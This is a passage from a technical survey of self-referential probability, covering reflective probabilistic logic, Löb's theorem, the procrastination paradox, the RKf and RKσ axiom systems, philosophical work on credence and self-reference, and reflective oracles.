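So the reasoner is certain that if P('L') ≥ 0.951, then Q. This differs from L only in having 0.951 in place of 0.95. If the probability of L were 0.9505, the condition in L would hold but the condition in line 1 would not. We could start from 0.9500001 instead, but never from 0.95, because D3 always requires some margin. If it required none, the reasoner would be certain of L, hence certain that P('L') ≥ 0.95, and hence certain of Q.

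It also matters that D3 is a list of separate statements, one for each pair of fractions e and s. If the reasoner could combine the list into the single belief "for every s > 0, P('A') ≥ 1 − a − s", it could conclude that P('A') ≥ 1 − a. That would remove the error, and Löb's proof would work again.

### A counterexample

A counterexample rules out a different proof of the theorem, a possibility one commenter had raised. Let F be a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The reasoner gives F probability 0, so by outer reflection it is certain that P('F') is below 0.1. It is therefore certain of "if P('F') ≥ 0.1, then F", because the first half is false. Löb's theorem would then make it certain of F, to which it gives probability 0. The same argument works with any other positive fraction in place of 0.1.

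PA can't make the corresponding move because it would have to prove its own consistency. The probabilistic reasoner only has to rule out that 0 = 1 has a *high probability*, and outer reflection lets it do that. The counterexample works in any system that satisfies D1 and knows that the probabilities of F and ¬F add up to roughly 1. If such a system also satisfies D2, it can't satisfy D3 without an error, since Löb's proof would otherwise make it certain of F.

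The counterexample doesn't directly cover the case where a reasoner is certain of "if A has any positive probability, then A". As the previous section showed, the reasoner can't always rule out that a sentence with probability 0 has a positive infinitesimal inner probability. The original argument was that this case is harmless, because having *some* positive probability is such a weak condition that a reasoner who thinks it implies A has more or less accepted A already.

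### A Löb sentence that is right about its own probability

The blog post *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* approaches the same question through truth-teller sentences. Löb's theorem settles whether Henkin's sentence is provable, but the 2013 logic allows three possible probabilities for a truth-teller. The post describes a failed attempt to narrow these down by proving an analogue of Löb's theorem.

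Let θ be any sentence, and let L now be a sentence equivalent to

P('L') > 0 → P('θ') = 1.

Suppose P(L) is positive. By outer reflection, the reasoner is certain that P('L') > 0. Given this, L implies P('θ') = 1, so the reasoner gives "P('θ') = 1" a positive probability. By the contrapositive of outer reflection, P(θ) is 1.

We have shown that if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1. This is L with outer probabilities in place of inner ones, but the reasoner can't infer L from it, which would give θ. Outer reflection applies only to strict inequalities such as P(L) > 0, whereas L amounts to "P('L') = 0 or P('θ') = 1", which contains two exact values. If θ is false, say 0 = 1, then P(L) = 0, so the reasoner is certain that L is false even though the corresponding statement about its outer probabilities is true.

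Changing the thresholds doesn't rescue the argument. The first step needs a strict inequality about L, and the last step would need a non-strict one. The post's author reports being confused by this for some time, until the contrapositive of outer reflection explained it. For PA, the nearest equivalent is □□φ → □φ. Every instance of this is true if PA is sound, but PA can't prove it in general.

### How much trust this allows

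The 2013 reasoner trusts its own judgement about any given sentence Q enough to assign probability at least 0.99 to the statement "if P('Q') ≥ 0.99, then Q". If P(Q) is below 0.99, the reasoner is certain that P('Q') is too, so it is certain of the statement. If P(Q) is at least 0.99, the statement's probability is too, because Q implies the statement.

With the threshold at 1, the same reasoning makes the reasoner certain of

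P('Q') = 1 → Q

for every sentence Q. This is the soundness schema, with certainty in place of proof. It causes no contradiction here, because exact certainty violates D1. The reasoner is certain of the sentence λ that is equivalent to P('λ') < 1, but it isn't certain that P('λ') = 1.

This is enough for the suggester-verifier agents of Fallenstein and Soares, which could not prove that whatever the successor's theory proves about utilities is true. There are finitely many observations and actions, so only finitely many such statements matter. Suppose that parent and successor share P, and that each departs from its fallback only when it is certain that another action is at least as good. The parent is certain of each instance of the schema, and therefore of all of them together, so it can approve a faster successor without predicting what the successor will do.

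In 2013 a reader asked whether the rest of the problem was now clear or would take more very difficult mathematics. One person replied that it was pretty much done, except that somebody would need to find a P that was both defined and computable, which was not trivial. Another, who had attended part of the workshop, was more reserved and would not rank the result with Judea Pearl's work on causal models. Both replied before anyone had published a test of the logic on the button problem.

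### The button again

Fallenstein and Soares cite a brief technical report by Fallenstein, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, for the finding that the 2013 logic suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the work on suggesters and verifiers, also mentioned the report. The following reconstruction shows how the paradox can arise in the 2013 logic.

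In each round n = 0, 1, 2, ... an agent either presses a button or waits. Let press(n) be the sentence "the agent presses in round n", and let later(n) be the sentence "there is some m > n for which press(m) is true". The agent doesn't care when it presses, so it waits if it is certain of a later press and otherwise presses now. A form of the diagonal lemma gives us a formula with

press(n) ↔ P('later(n)') < 1.

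Let qₙ be the outer probability of later(n), and suppose qₙ < 1 for some n. Since later(n + 1) implies later(n), qₙ₊₁ < 1 too. By outer reflection, the reasoner is certain that P('later(n + 1)') < 1, and so is certain that the agent presses in round n + 1. But then it is certain of later(n), so qₙ = 1, a contradiction. Hence qₙ = 1 for every n, and an agent that acts on these probabilities waits forever.

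One could still blame the infinitesimal errors in the reasoner's beliefs about itself. The reasoner isn't certain that P('later(n)') is *exactly* 1. It might think that the value is very slightly lower, and that the agent therefore presses in every round. Its beliefs about the future would then be reasonable, given a very small mistake about the present.

A button that becomes more valuable removes this excuse. Let a press be worth 1/2 in round 0, 2/3 in round 1, 3/4 in round 2 and (n + 1)/(n + 2) in round n, and let never pressing be worth 0. A press after round n is worth at least (n + 2)/(n + 3), so waiting is worth at least qₙ times that amount. The agent waits if this is no less than the value of pressing now, which works out as qₙ ≥ tₙ, where

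tₙ = 1 − 1/(n + 2)².

The thresholds are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. They rise towards 1 but never reach it. The agent's rule is now

press(n) ↔ P('later(n)') < tₙ.

1. Suppose qₙ < tₙ for some n. Then qₙ₊₁ ≤ qₙ < tₙ < tₙ₊₁, so the reasoner is certain that P('later(n + 1)') < tₙ₊₁. It is therefore certain of press(n + 1), and so of later(n). That makes qₙ equal to 1, which contradicts qₙ < tₙ.
2. So qₙ ≥ tₙ for every n. For every m > n we also have qₙ ≥ qₘ ≥ tₘ, and tₘ gets as close to 1 as we like. So qₙ is 1.
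3. Since 1 is greater than tₙ, the reasoner is certain that P('later(n)') > tₙ, and therefore certain that the agent does not press in round n.

The reasoner gives probability 0 to a press in each particular round, but probability 1 to a press in some round. The agent never presses, so the reasoner is right about every single round and wrong only in predicting that a press will eventually happen. Because of this mistake, the agent gets nothing, whereas pressing at once would have been worth 1/2.

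### Worlds with infinite numbers

The reasoner is certain that some round has a press, but for each n it is also certain that round n has none, so the sentences it is certain of form an ω-inconsistent theory. The Gaifman condition rules this out, because it requires the probability of a press in some round to equal the limit of the probabilities of a press by round n, and those are all 0. So no coherent P that satisfies outer reflection can also satisfy the Gaifman condition. This conflict is related to a theorem about truth predicates that the philosopher Vann McGee proved in 1985.

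The reflective reasoner assigns all its probability to worlds with extra infinite numbers, and in each of these worlds the agent presses the button in a round whose number is infinite. The earlier mixture of a theory containing Gödel's sentence with one containing its negation breaks the condition more mildly, because it assigns only half its probability to worlds with extra infinite numbers.

Replacing the exact function P with an approximate relation doesn't help. Each step of the argument compares a probability with a threshold that differs from it by a definite amount, so the argument still works with an approximation. Making P easier to compute doesn't help either. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* constructs a coherent P that satisfies outer reflection, so the button argument applies to it too.

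One could keep the Gaifman condition and give up outer reflection, but then no arithmetical formula defines P. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* therefore turns to arithmetically definable probability functions, which requires giving up the Gaifman condition.

Another response is to change the agent's goals. According to *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, Fallenstein suggested allowing only goals for which sufficiently late actions make little difference. Suppose a press in round n is worth 1/2ⁿ. A reasoner certain that nobody presses in rounds 0 to 29 can then expect at most 1/2³⁰, about one part in a billion, from a later press. Its belief that someone will press later is still false, but it no longer affects any important decision.

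It is less clear whether people's goals are like that. In the discussion of that post, its author asked whether a wonderful civilization that lasts for some finite time and then dies could, if that time were long enough, be almost as good as one that lasts forever. Someone who answers no cares about the infinite future in the way that makes the button argument work. The difference between consistency and soundness for the natural numbers also came up in that discussion, and it matters in practice here because a consistent reasoner can be wrong about whether something ever happens.

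### A true principle that the reasoner rejects

Outer reflection is a fact about the reasoner, stated from outside. It would be natural to want the reasoner to believe it too. Let R be the following sentence of the reasoner's own language:

P is coherent, and for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a < P('φ') < b') = 1.

The second half is inner reflection. Christiano, Fallenstein and a colleague were trying to build a probabilistic logic that could reason usefully about itself, and hoped that the reasoner might give R a positive probability. It could then condition on R repeatedly, as it would on any piece of evidence, and gain more power to reason about itself each time. This process resembles the tower of theories.

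It was already known that a coherent P that satisfies outer reflection cannot be certain of R. Such a P also cannot assign R a positive probability, which was all the hope required. The sentence λ, equivalent to P('λ') < 1, is enough to show this.

1. P(λ) is 1, by the argument in the previous section.
2. The reasoner can repeat that argument about its inner probabilities. Suppose R is true and P('λ') < 1. By inner reflection, "P('λ') < 1" has inner probability 1. By coherence, so does the equivalent sentence λ. This contradicts P('λ') < 1. So R implies P('λ') = 1.
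3. P('λ') = 1 implies that λ is false. So the reasoner is certain that R implies ¬λ.
4. Therefore P(R) is at most P(¬λ), which is 0.

Conditioning on R is then impossible. This is odd, because R accurately describes the reasoner if we read P as its outer probabilities. The reasoner is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle, yet it is certain that R is false. In the world it believes in, P('λ') is infinitesimally less than 1, which is enough to break inner reflection.

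Either principle can hold without the other. A reasoner that is certain of R can be built from a model of ZFC in which the symbol P refers to a function Q that is coherent and reflective in the 2013 sense. The reasoner gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true in the model and 0 to every other sentence. It correctly believes that Q is coherent and reflective, but its own probabilities differ from Q's. For instance, it gives λ probability 0, while Q gives it 1. So a reasoner can endorse the reflection principle for another function's probabilities, but not for its own.

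### Allowing an error inside the principle

A reader of the impossibility proof suggested a weaker inner principle, with some fixed ε > 0:

if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε') = 1.

The idea came from trying to break the button argument by preventing the reasoner from establishing that the probability of an eventual press is above 1 − ε. The reply was partly encouraging, because if we also replace "= 1" with "> 1 − ε", the reasoner is certain of the principle for each particular φ, a and b.

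To see this, let ψ be the sentence a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε, and suppose the reasoner gives positive probability to a failure, meaning that a < P('φ') < b but P('ψ') ≤ 1 − ε. By the contrapositive of outer reflection, a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. So a − ε < P(φ) < b + ε, and by outer reflection the reasoner is certain of ψ. By outer reflection again, it is certain that P('ψ') > 1 − ε. It therefore gives the failure probability 0, contrary to the assumption.

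This doesn't change the result for the button, because the argument above uses only outer reflection, which the reasoner still fully satisfies. Blocking the argument would require making the reasoner's self-knowledge coarser in the outer principle. For example, if the reasoner knew its probabilities only to within 0.01, step 3 would stop working at round 8, where the threshold reaches 0.99. From then on, the argument would no longer show that the reasoner is certain the agent waits.

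The commenter who replied also pointed out that the goal is a single sentence covering all φ, a and b. An agent needs this if its successor might act on any of infinitely many claims, because the agent can't check them one at a time. The commenter remembered that Christiano had a proof that this is impossible when ε is small enough, but not how the proof went. A later comment sketched a possible argument, which builds a kind of liar sentence from a function that changes gradually but moves every point by at least some fixed distance, so that no assignment of probabilities comes close to being stable. (Such a function needs infinitely many dimensions, because a continuous function from a finite-dimensional ball to itself always leaves some point where it is.) The writer of that comment asked somebody to check the idea and write it up, and said it might rule out only a slightly stronger principle.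 Another reader asked whether ε could vary with φ, and was told that it might, but that nobody had a good rule for choosing it.

The Gaifman condition would close this gap. A reasoner that satisfied it and was certain of the weakened principle in each case would also be certain of the general statement, because the general statement's probability would be the limit of the probabilities that the first n cases all hold. The condition would also stop the reasoner from expecting a press without expecting it in any particular round. The reasoner can accept any finite number of its own conclusions, but outer reflection rules out the condition that would take it from each case to all of them. This restriction, rather than Löb's theorem, now keeps the reasoner from trusting a successor.

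## Axioms for self-referential probability in philosophical logic (1984 to 2024)

Philosophers had been asking since the 1980s how far a rational person should trust her own later beliefs. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, which in effect makes present credence (degree of belief) equal to expected later credence. Let Prₜ(φ | ψ) be a person's credence in φ at time t, given ψ. For every later time s and every number a, the principle requires

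Prₜ(φ | Prₛ(φ) = a) = a,

provided that the condition has positive probability. For example, someone who thinks that by this evening her credence in rain will be either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal chances, should now have a credence of 0.6.

The principle has well-known counterexamples. If you might take a drug tomorrow that makes people confident they can fly, you should not now think that you will be able to fly, given that tomorrow you will be sure of it. Drugs don't affect the special case where s and t are the same time:

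Pr(φ | Pr(φ) = a) = a.

This same-time version, which van Fraassen took to be uncontroversial, contradicts the axioms of probability once the language contains sentences about their own probabilities. Several weaker principles do too.

### When a belief affects its own truth

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that self-referential sentences can make it rational to violate the axioms of probability. Campbell-Moore illustrates the problem with an example adapted from Greaves. Alice can't hide what she thinks from her insecure boss, who will promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2.

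A standard argument for coherence appeals to accuracy. *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection* states that, however we measure accuracy, for any incoherent credences there is an alternative that is more accurate whatever the world is like. Caie objected that, when assessing credences, an agent should only care about the world that would result if she adopted them.

Let c be her credence that she gets the promotion and d her credence that she doesn't, and measure inaccuracy by the sum of the squared errors. If c is at least 1/2, she isn't promoted, and her inaccuracy is c² + (1 − d)². If c is below 1/2, she is promoted, and it is (1 − c)² + d². The best choice is c = 1/2 and d = 1, which add up to 3/2 and give an inaccuracy of 1/4. The best coherent choice is 1/2 for both, with an inaccuracy of 1/2.

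According to the standard argument, Alice should move from (1/2, 1) to, say, (1/4, 3/4), which is closer to the truth whether or not she is promoted. But if she moved, her boss would promote her, and her inaccuracy would rise from 0.25 to 1.125.

Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 that Caie's criterion has unacceptable consequences. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, it depends on the measure of inaccuracy, conflicts with arguments from betting, and leads to failures of introspection. To illustrate the dependence on the measure, one can construct two self-referential sentences for which an agent's best options are to miss the truth by 0.6 on one and not at all on the other, or to miss it by 0.4 on both. The two smaller misses have the lower total inaccuracy by squared error (0.32 against 0.36), but the single larger miss has the lower total by the logarithmic score, another standard measure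 (0.92 against 1.02).

The introspection objection is more damaging, because one of Caie's own arguments against coherence was that it conflicts with introspection. In her thesis, Campbell-Moore adds that the criterion can require negative credences and different credences in logically equivalent sentences.

Betting doesn't settle what Alice should believe either. Suppose a bookmaker knows her credence c and trades tickets that pay 1 if she is promoted. If c is below 1/2, he buys a ticket from her for c, she is promoted, and she loses 1 − c. If c is 1/2 or more, he sells her a ticket for c, she is not promoted, and she loses c. She loses at least 1/2 whatever she believes. Campbell-Moore concludes that in such cases an agent should not bet according to her credences. She also suggests that an agent should judge the accuracy of possible credences by the credences she has now.

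Another response, which Andy Egan and Adam Elga gave in 2005, is that Alice should refuse to believe the rule about her boss. But the diagonal lemma gives a sentence π that PA proves equivalent to "the probability of π is not 1/2 or more", and nobody who accepts PA can refuse to believe this equivalence. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, recommends suspending judgment about such sentences.

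### Ranges instead of single probabilities

A ban on self-referential sentences would be hard to formulate, because ordinary facts can make a sentence self-referential. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, imagines a politician, Smith, who announces that he isn't confident of anything the next Prime Minister says that day. If Smith wins the election, his remark applies to itself.

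Her alternative adapts Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which evaluates sentences in stages and leaves some without a value. A model contains several possible worlds and specifies, for each world, how likely the agent in that world considers each of the others. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn with equal numbers of yellow, blue and red balls, and tells the agent only that it is not yellow.

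1. We evaluate sentences that mention neither truth nor probability. "The ball is blue" is true in the blue world and false in the others.
2. We can now evaluate "the probability of blue is 1/2". It is true in the blue and red worlds.
3. The agent is certain of this in both worlds, so "the probability that the probability of blue is 1/2 is 1" also becomes true there.

The process never changes a value it has already assigned, so it eventually reaches a point where another step adds nothing. Some sentences still have no value at that point. If an agent considers three worlds equally likely, and φ is true in one, false in another and without a value in the third, the probability of φ is only known to lie between 1/3 and 2/3. In a model with a single world, π never gets a value, and its probability ranges from 0 to 1.

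This approach keeps two principles that the 2013 logic of Christiano and co-authors gives up. The first is introspection, which is consistent when stated with a truth predicate, so that "P(φ) ≥ a" has probability 1 if it is true. Sentences without a value are not true, so π causes no contradiction. The second is the Gaifman condition, which holds for the lower and upper ends of the ranges if the measures on worlds are countably additive, meaning that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up in the usual way. Campbell-Moore notes that the 2013 logic fails the Gaifman condition for λ, the sentence equivalent to P('λ') < 1. The reasoner is certain that P('λ') is at most 1 − 1/n for some n, but gives this probability 0 for each particular n.

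But the resulting notion of probability is weaker. If λ has no value, neither does "λ or not λ", so the lower end of that tautology's range is 0. The final models follow classical logic because "P(φ) ≥ a" counts as false in them whenever it has no value. As a result, π is true in the model even though the model's truth predicate does not apply to π.

### The systems RKf and RKσ

In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) keep classical logic and a single probability for each sentence, and ask which axioms are then possible. "Type-free" means that probability applies to sentences that themselves mention probability. They start from two principles about truth, factivity and necessitation, that are inconsistent together. Factivity is the principle "if A is true, then A", and necessitation is the rule that lets one infer from a proof of A that A is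 true. Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard's theory of truth keeps necessitation and gives up factivity. A rival theory, named KF after Kripke and Solomon Feferman, keeps factivity and gives up necessitation.

For probability the choice is easier. "If φ has probability 1, then φ" is not very plausible, since it seems reasonable to give probability 1 to a simple observation that could have turned out otherwise. So the authors keep necessitation. Their finitely additive system, RKf, has these axioms and one rule:

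1. The usual axioms for the rational numbers and PA for the natural numbers, with induction also for properties that mention Pr.
2. Pr assigns single values, which lie between 0 and 1.
3. If φ does not mention Pr, then Pr(φ) = 1 if and only if φ.
4. Pr(φ or ψ) is at least as large as Pr(φ) and Pr(ψ).
5. Pr(φ or ψ) = Pr(φ) + Pr(ψ) − Pr(φ and ψ).
6. Pr(¬φ) = 1 − Pr(φ).
7. Necessitation: from a proof of φ, infer Pr(φ) = 1.

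Axiom 3 makes the agent omniscient about arithmetic. The agent assigns Goldbach's conjecture probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so the system does not model an agent with limited time to compute. One can add empirical facts as premises, but not as axioms, because necessitation would then make the agent certain of them.

The countably additive system, RKσ, uses real numbers, so that it can talk about limits, and adds the Gaifman condition as an axiom.

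### Certainty about one's own certainty

Necessitation makes RKf less tolerant of further axioms than it looks. Suppose we add

if Pr(φ) = 1, then Pr('Pr(φ) = 1') = 1.

The sentence λ, now equivalent to Pr(λ) < 1, again produces a contradiction. The new axiom implies that if Pr(λ) = 1, then Pr(¬λ) = 1. Both cannot hold, so the enlarged system proves Pr(λ) < 1. It therefore proves λ, and by necessitation Pr(λ) = 1.

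Löb's theorem explains this result. If we read □φ as Pr(φ) = 1, necessitation is the derivability condition D1, coherence gives D2, and the new axiom is D3, so Löb's theorem would hold for certainty. But RKf proves that 0 = 1 does not have probability 1. It therefore proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, from which Löb's theorem would yield 0 = 1.

The proof uses necessitation on consequences of the new axiom, so it only rules out an agent who satisfies RKf, has this kind of introspection and is certain of having it. As Cieśliński and colleagues point out, this leaves open whether an agent who satisfies RKf can have such introspection without being certain of it. The converse axiom, "if φ has probability 1 of having probability 1, then φ has probability 1", is consistent with RKf.

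RKf also cannot consistently include the statement that whatever the system proves has probability 1, even though necessitation guarantees this for each theorem separately. Suppose a consistent system S contained RKf and proved this general statement about itself. Then S would prove that if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 has probability 1. Since S also proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0, it would prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The argument works even though probability 1 does not imply truth, because it needs only the agent's certainty that 0 ≠ 1.

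### The same-time reflection principle

Now add van Fraassen's same-time principle to RKf instead, with λ as before.

1. Suppose Pr('Pr(λ) = 1') is positive. By the principle with a = 1, λ has probability 1 given that Pr(λ) = 1.
2. But λ is equivalent to Pr(λ) < 1, so "λ and Pr(λ) = 1" is a contradiction. Given that Pr(λ) = 1, the probability of λ is therefore 0, which contradicts line 1.
3. So Pr('Pr(λ) = 1') = 0.
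4. "Pr(λ) = 1" is equivalent to ¬λ, so Pr(¬λ) = 0 and Pr(λ) = 1.
5. We have now proved Pr(λ) = 1, so by necessitation Pr('Pr(λ) = 1') = 1. This contradicts line 3.

The result also counts against van Fraassen's original principle about later credences. Suppose a person's credences stay the same until tomorrow because she gets no new evidence and has no other reason to change her mind. She might well be certain today that they will stay the same. Yet Cieśliński and colleagues show that if they do, and she satisfies both RKf and van Fraassen's principle, she must give their staying the same a probability below 1.

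The principle still fails if intervals replace exact values. Campbell-Moore considers the requirement that your present credence in φ, given that your later credence in φ will lie between a and b, should also lie between a and b. Let ψ be equivalent to "my later credence in ψ will be below 1/2". Given that your later credence in ψ will be 1/2 or more, ψ is false and has probability 0, which is outside the required range. You must therefore give this condition probability 0, and so be certain of ψ. But then you are also certain of ψ given that your later credence in ψ will lie between 0 and 1/2, and this certainty is again outside the required range.

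This argument uses only coherence and the equivalence for ψ. It works no matter whose credence ψ is about, so it applies equally to deferring to an expert or to objective chances. It does depend on the sharp boundary at 1/2, and the self-trust theorem for logical inductors avoids the problem by using a gradual boundary.

A much weaker principle also causes trouble. Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, requires only that

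Pr(φ and Pr(φ) = 0) = 0.

Schechter's argument starts from the principle that a rational person gives zero credence to any sentence of the form "A, and the rational credence in A is zero", where A might be "it is raining". Let L be equivalent to Pr(L) = 0, where Pr is rational credence. Then "L and Pr(L) = 0" is equivalent to L, so the principle gives Pr(L) = 0, which is equivalent to L. This proves L, so its probability can't be 0. The argument does not use proof by contradiction or the law that every sentence is either true or false, so the usual ways of weakening logic to block the liar paradox don't block it. Possible responses include rejecting the principle or restricting it to sentences that have a credence, but Schechter thinks every response has to give up something very plausible.

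The 2013 logic is one example of giving up the principle as an axiom. Every reasoner in that logic satisfies Schechter's condition if we read the first Pr as outer probability and the second as inner. If "φ and P('φ') = 0" had positive probability, so would φ, and the reasoner would be certain that P('φ') is positive. But no contradiction follows, because P('L') may be infinitesimal rather than 0 when L has outer probability 0.

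### Why RKσ is ω-inconsistent and RKf is not

In 1985 Vann McGee proved a theorem that applies to the Friedman–Sheard theory of truth and shows that it is ω-inconsistent. Cieśliński and colleagues adapt the proof to RKσ. Using the diagonal lemma, we can find a sentence γ equivalent to "at least one of C₁, C₂, C₃, ... is false", where

- C₁ is "γ has probability 1",
- C₂ is "C₁ has probability 1",
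- C₃ is "C₂ has probability 1", and so on.

Suppose γ is false. Then every Cₙ is true. Since C₂, C₃, ... are true, each of C₁, C₂, ... has probability 1, and so does every finite conjunction of them. By the Gaifman condition, "every Cₙ is true" then has probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to ¬γ, so Pr(¬γ) = 1. But C₁ is true, so Pr(γ) = 1, a contradiction.

RKσ therefore proves γ. It then proves C₁ by necessitation, C₂ by applying necessitation again, and so on for each n. It thus proves every Cₙ and also proves that some Cₙ is false. The button example has the same structure, since somebody will certainly press the button, but not on any particular day.

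RKσ is nevertheless consistent, because any proof uses necessitation only finitely many times. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) recounts Volker Halbach's earlier proof that every finite part of the Friedman–Sheard theory is true of the ordinary numbers under some interpretation of truth. These interpretations can be found by repeated revision. At stage 0, every sentence has probability 0. At each later stage, a sentence has probability 1 if it was true at the stage before, and 0 otherwise. At stage 0, C₁ is false, so γ is true. At stage 1, C₁ is true and C₂ is false. At stage 2, C₁ and C₂ are true and C₃ is false. At every stage some Cₙ is false, as γ requires, but n keeps growing. A proof with finitely many necessitation steps has a true conclusion at all sufficiently late stages, so it can't end in a contradiction, though no single stage makes all the theorems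 true.

RKf avoids this problem because it lacks the Gaifman condition. Even if each Cₙ has probability 1, it doesn't follow in RKf that "every Cₙ is true" has probability 1, so RKf never proves γ. All its theorems are true of the ordinary numbers under a suitable interpretation of Pr. We can construct one by collecting the sentences that are true at every stage from some point on, extending them to a complete and consistent set, and assigning probability 1 to the sentences in that set and 0 to all others.

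In this interpretation the agent is certain of each Cₙ, since each is true from stage n onward. The agent is also certain of γ, which is true at every stage. But γ is now false, because every Cₙ is true. So the theory RKf avoids ω-inconsistency, but an agent who satisfies it can still have ω-inconsistent beliefs.

### The authors' verdict and the open questions

Cieśliński and colleagues regard RKf as a minimal, trustworthy background for studying more controversial principles. They reject RKσ for this purpose because they consider its ω-inconsistency "almost as bad as full inconsistency", even though every theorem of RKσ that does not mention Pr is true. They point out that Bruno de Finetti and others had long doubted whether degrees of belief must be countably additive, which makes the Gaifman condition easier to give up. Choosing RKf is reasonable for a theory of rational belief, but it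 has a drawback for an agent that acts on its beliefs, because RKf does not rule out endless postponement.

It remained unknown which general laws hold in RKf for "has probability 1" when it is treated like "necessarily" in modal logic. It was also unknown whether a consistent extension of RKf can prove, for every sentence, that the sentence has probability 1 conditional on the extension proving it. This would be a conditional form of the principle that whatever a theory proves is true, which Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent theory from proving about itself. A reviewer suggested assigning probabilities only to "grounded" sentences, which would exclude the self-referential ones and might make countable additivity safe to assume.

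The authors also ask what a KF-like theory of probability would look like. Campbell-Moore's 2015 paper contains a candidate, which adds probability to the KF axioms but uses ranges instead of single values. Her axioms completely describe her models only with an added rule that draws a conclusion from infinitely many premises, which no computer can apply.

### Comparison with the interval principle of 2013

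The 2013 logic avoids the contradiction that exact introspection causes by allowing a small error: if a < P(φ) < b, the reasoner is certain that a < P('φ') < b. This principle cannot be added to RKf as an axiom with Pr for both probabilities. With a = −1 and b = 1, it implies that if Pr(φ) < 1, then Pr('Pr(φ) < 1') = 1, which Cieśliński and colleagues show is inconsistent with RKf. As in the 2013 logic, it would follow that Pr(λ) = 1. But in RKf, Pr(λ) = 1 is equivalent to ¬λ, so by necessitation ¬λ would have probability 1 too.

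So approximate introspection can be true of a coherent reasoner, but it can't be an axiom of a system like RKf, whose theorems the agent must believe with certainty. The philosophers' result agrees with the earlier finding that a reflective reasoner in the 2013 logic gives probability 0 to its own coherence together with inner reflection. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves a form of approximate introspection for a computable reasoner that learns about its own probabilities over time instead of starting with an axiom about them.

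## Oracles that answer self-referential questions at random (2015 to 2026)

The 2013 logic assigns a probability to every sentence of its language, including general claims about infinitely many numbers. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies the same idea to the simpler case of computer programs' outputs.

They started from game theory. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that have each other's source code. If each runs the other's code to predict its move, neither ever halts. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it determines only whether ordinary programs halt, not programs that consult a halting oracle themselves.

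A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. A query consists of a machine M and a fraction p between 0 and 1. M may toss coins and consult the oracle, and with probability 1 it halts and outputs 0 or 1. The query asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p, and the oracle follows two rules:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
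- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random with any odds. Separate calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query.

### A machine that does the opposite

A program can contain a description of its own code, by a construction much like the diagonal lemma. So there is a machine M that submits the query (M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer.

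No fixed answer is correct. If the oracle always answers 1, M always outputs 0. M then outputs 1 with probability 0, which is below 1/2, so the oracle should have answered 0. If the oracle always answers 0, M always outputs 1, so the oracle should have answered 1.

Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability r, so M outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is below 1/2, then 1 − r is above 1/2, and the first rule requires r = 1. If r is above 1/2, the second rule requires r = 0. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be 1/2. M then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and the rules allow the oracle to randomise at that value.

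With a threshold of 0.3, M becomes a mechanical version of the 30% sentence from the 2013 logic. It outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3, and the uncertainty is in the oracle's answer.

A machine that outputs the oracle's answer, not its opposite, corresponds to a truth-teller. The rules then allow r to be 0, 1/2 or 1, so different reflective oracles can have different values of r.

### Why such an oracle exists

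The existence proof uses the same fixed-point theorem as the 2013 proof, with machines in place of sentences.

1. A candidate consists of two lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The number query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, p), and eval(M) is the probability that M outputs 1. The candidates form a convex and compact set.
2. Each candidate has a set of corrections. In a correction, query(M, p) is 1 if the old eval(M) was above p, 0 if it was below p, and any number if it was equal to p. The new eval(M) comes from the first step of M's computation. If M halts at once, it is M's output. If M tosses a coin or consults the oracle, it is the average of the old values for the two machines that can result, weighted by their probabilities.
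3. Every candidate has at least one correction, and a mixture of two corrections is again a correction. The corrections also have a closed graph, because if eval(M) is strictly above p, it stays above p under small enough changes.
4. By the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, some candidate is a correction of itself. Its eval values are consistent with one step of computation, and therefore with any number of steps. If M halts with probability 1, eval(M) is then the true probability that M outputs 1, so the query values describe a reflective oracle.

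Unlike the 2013 proof, this one uses no theory or models, so no infinitesimals arise. A machine that halts has an ordinary probability of outputting 1, and the oracle's answers place that probability on the correct side of every threshold.

The drawback is that no query directly expresses a general claim such as Goldbach's conjecture. The nearest substitute is a machine that searches for a counterexample, but it may run forever. Fallenstein and colleagues extend their proof to such machines by letting the oracle split the probability of an endless run between the outputs 0 and 1 in any proportion. The oracle can therefore answer as if an endless search had ended with either result.

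### From random answers to equilibrium play

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, whose expected utilities u₀ and u₁ lie between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a machine E that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, then submits the query (E, 1/2) and takes the action that matches the answer. This probability is above 1/2 if action 1 is better and below 1/2 if action 0 is better, so the agent takes the better action. In a tie, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may randomise.

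When several such agents share an oracle, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. This holds if the program simulating their world always halts and each agent evaluates an action by its causal effects while the other agents' programs stay fixed. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a finite game with rational payoffs arises from some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, the oracle must answer both players' queries with even odds.

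### Nobody has to press the button

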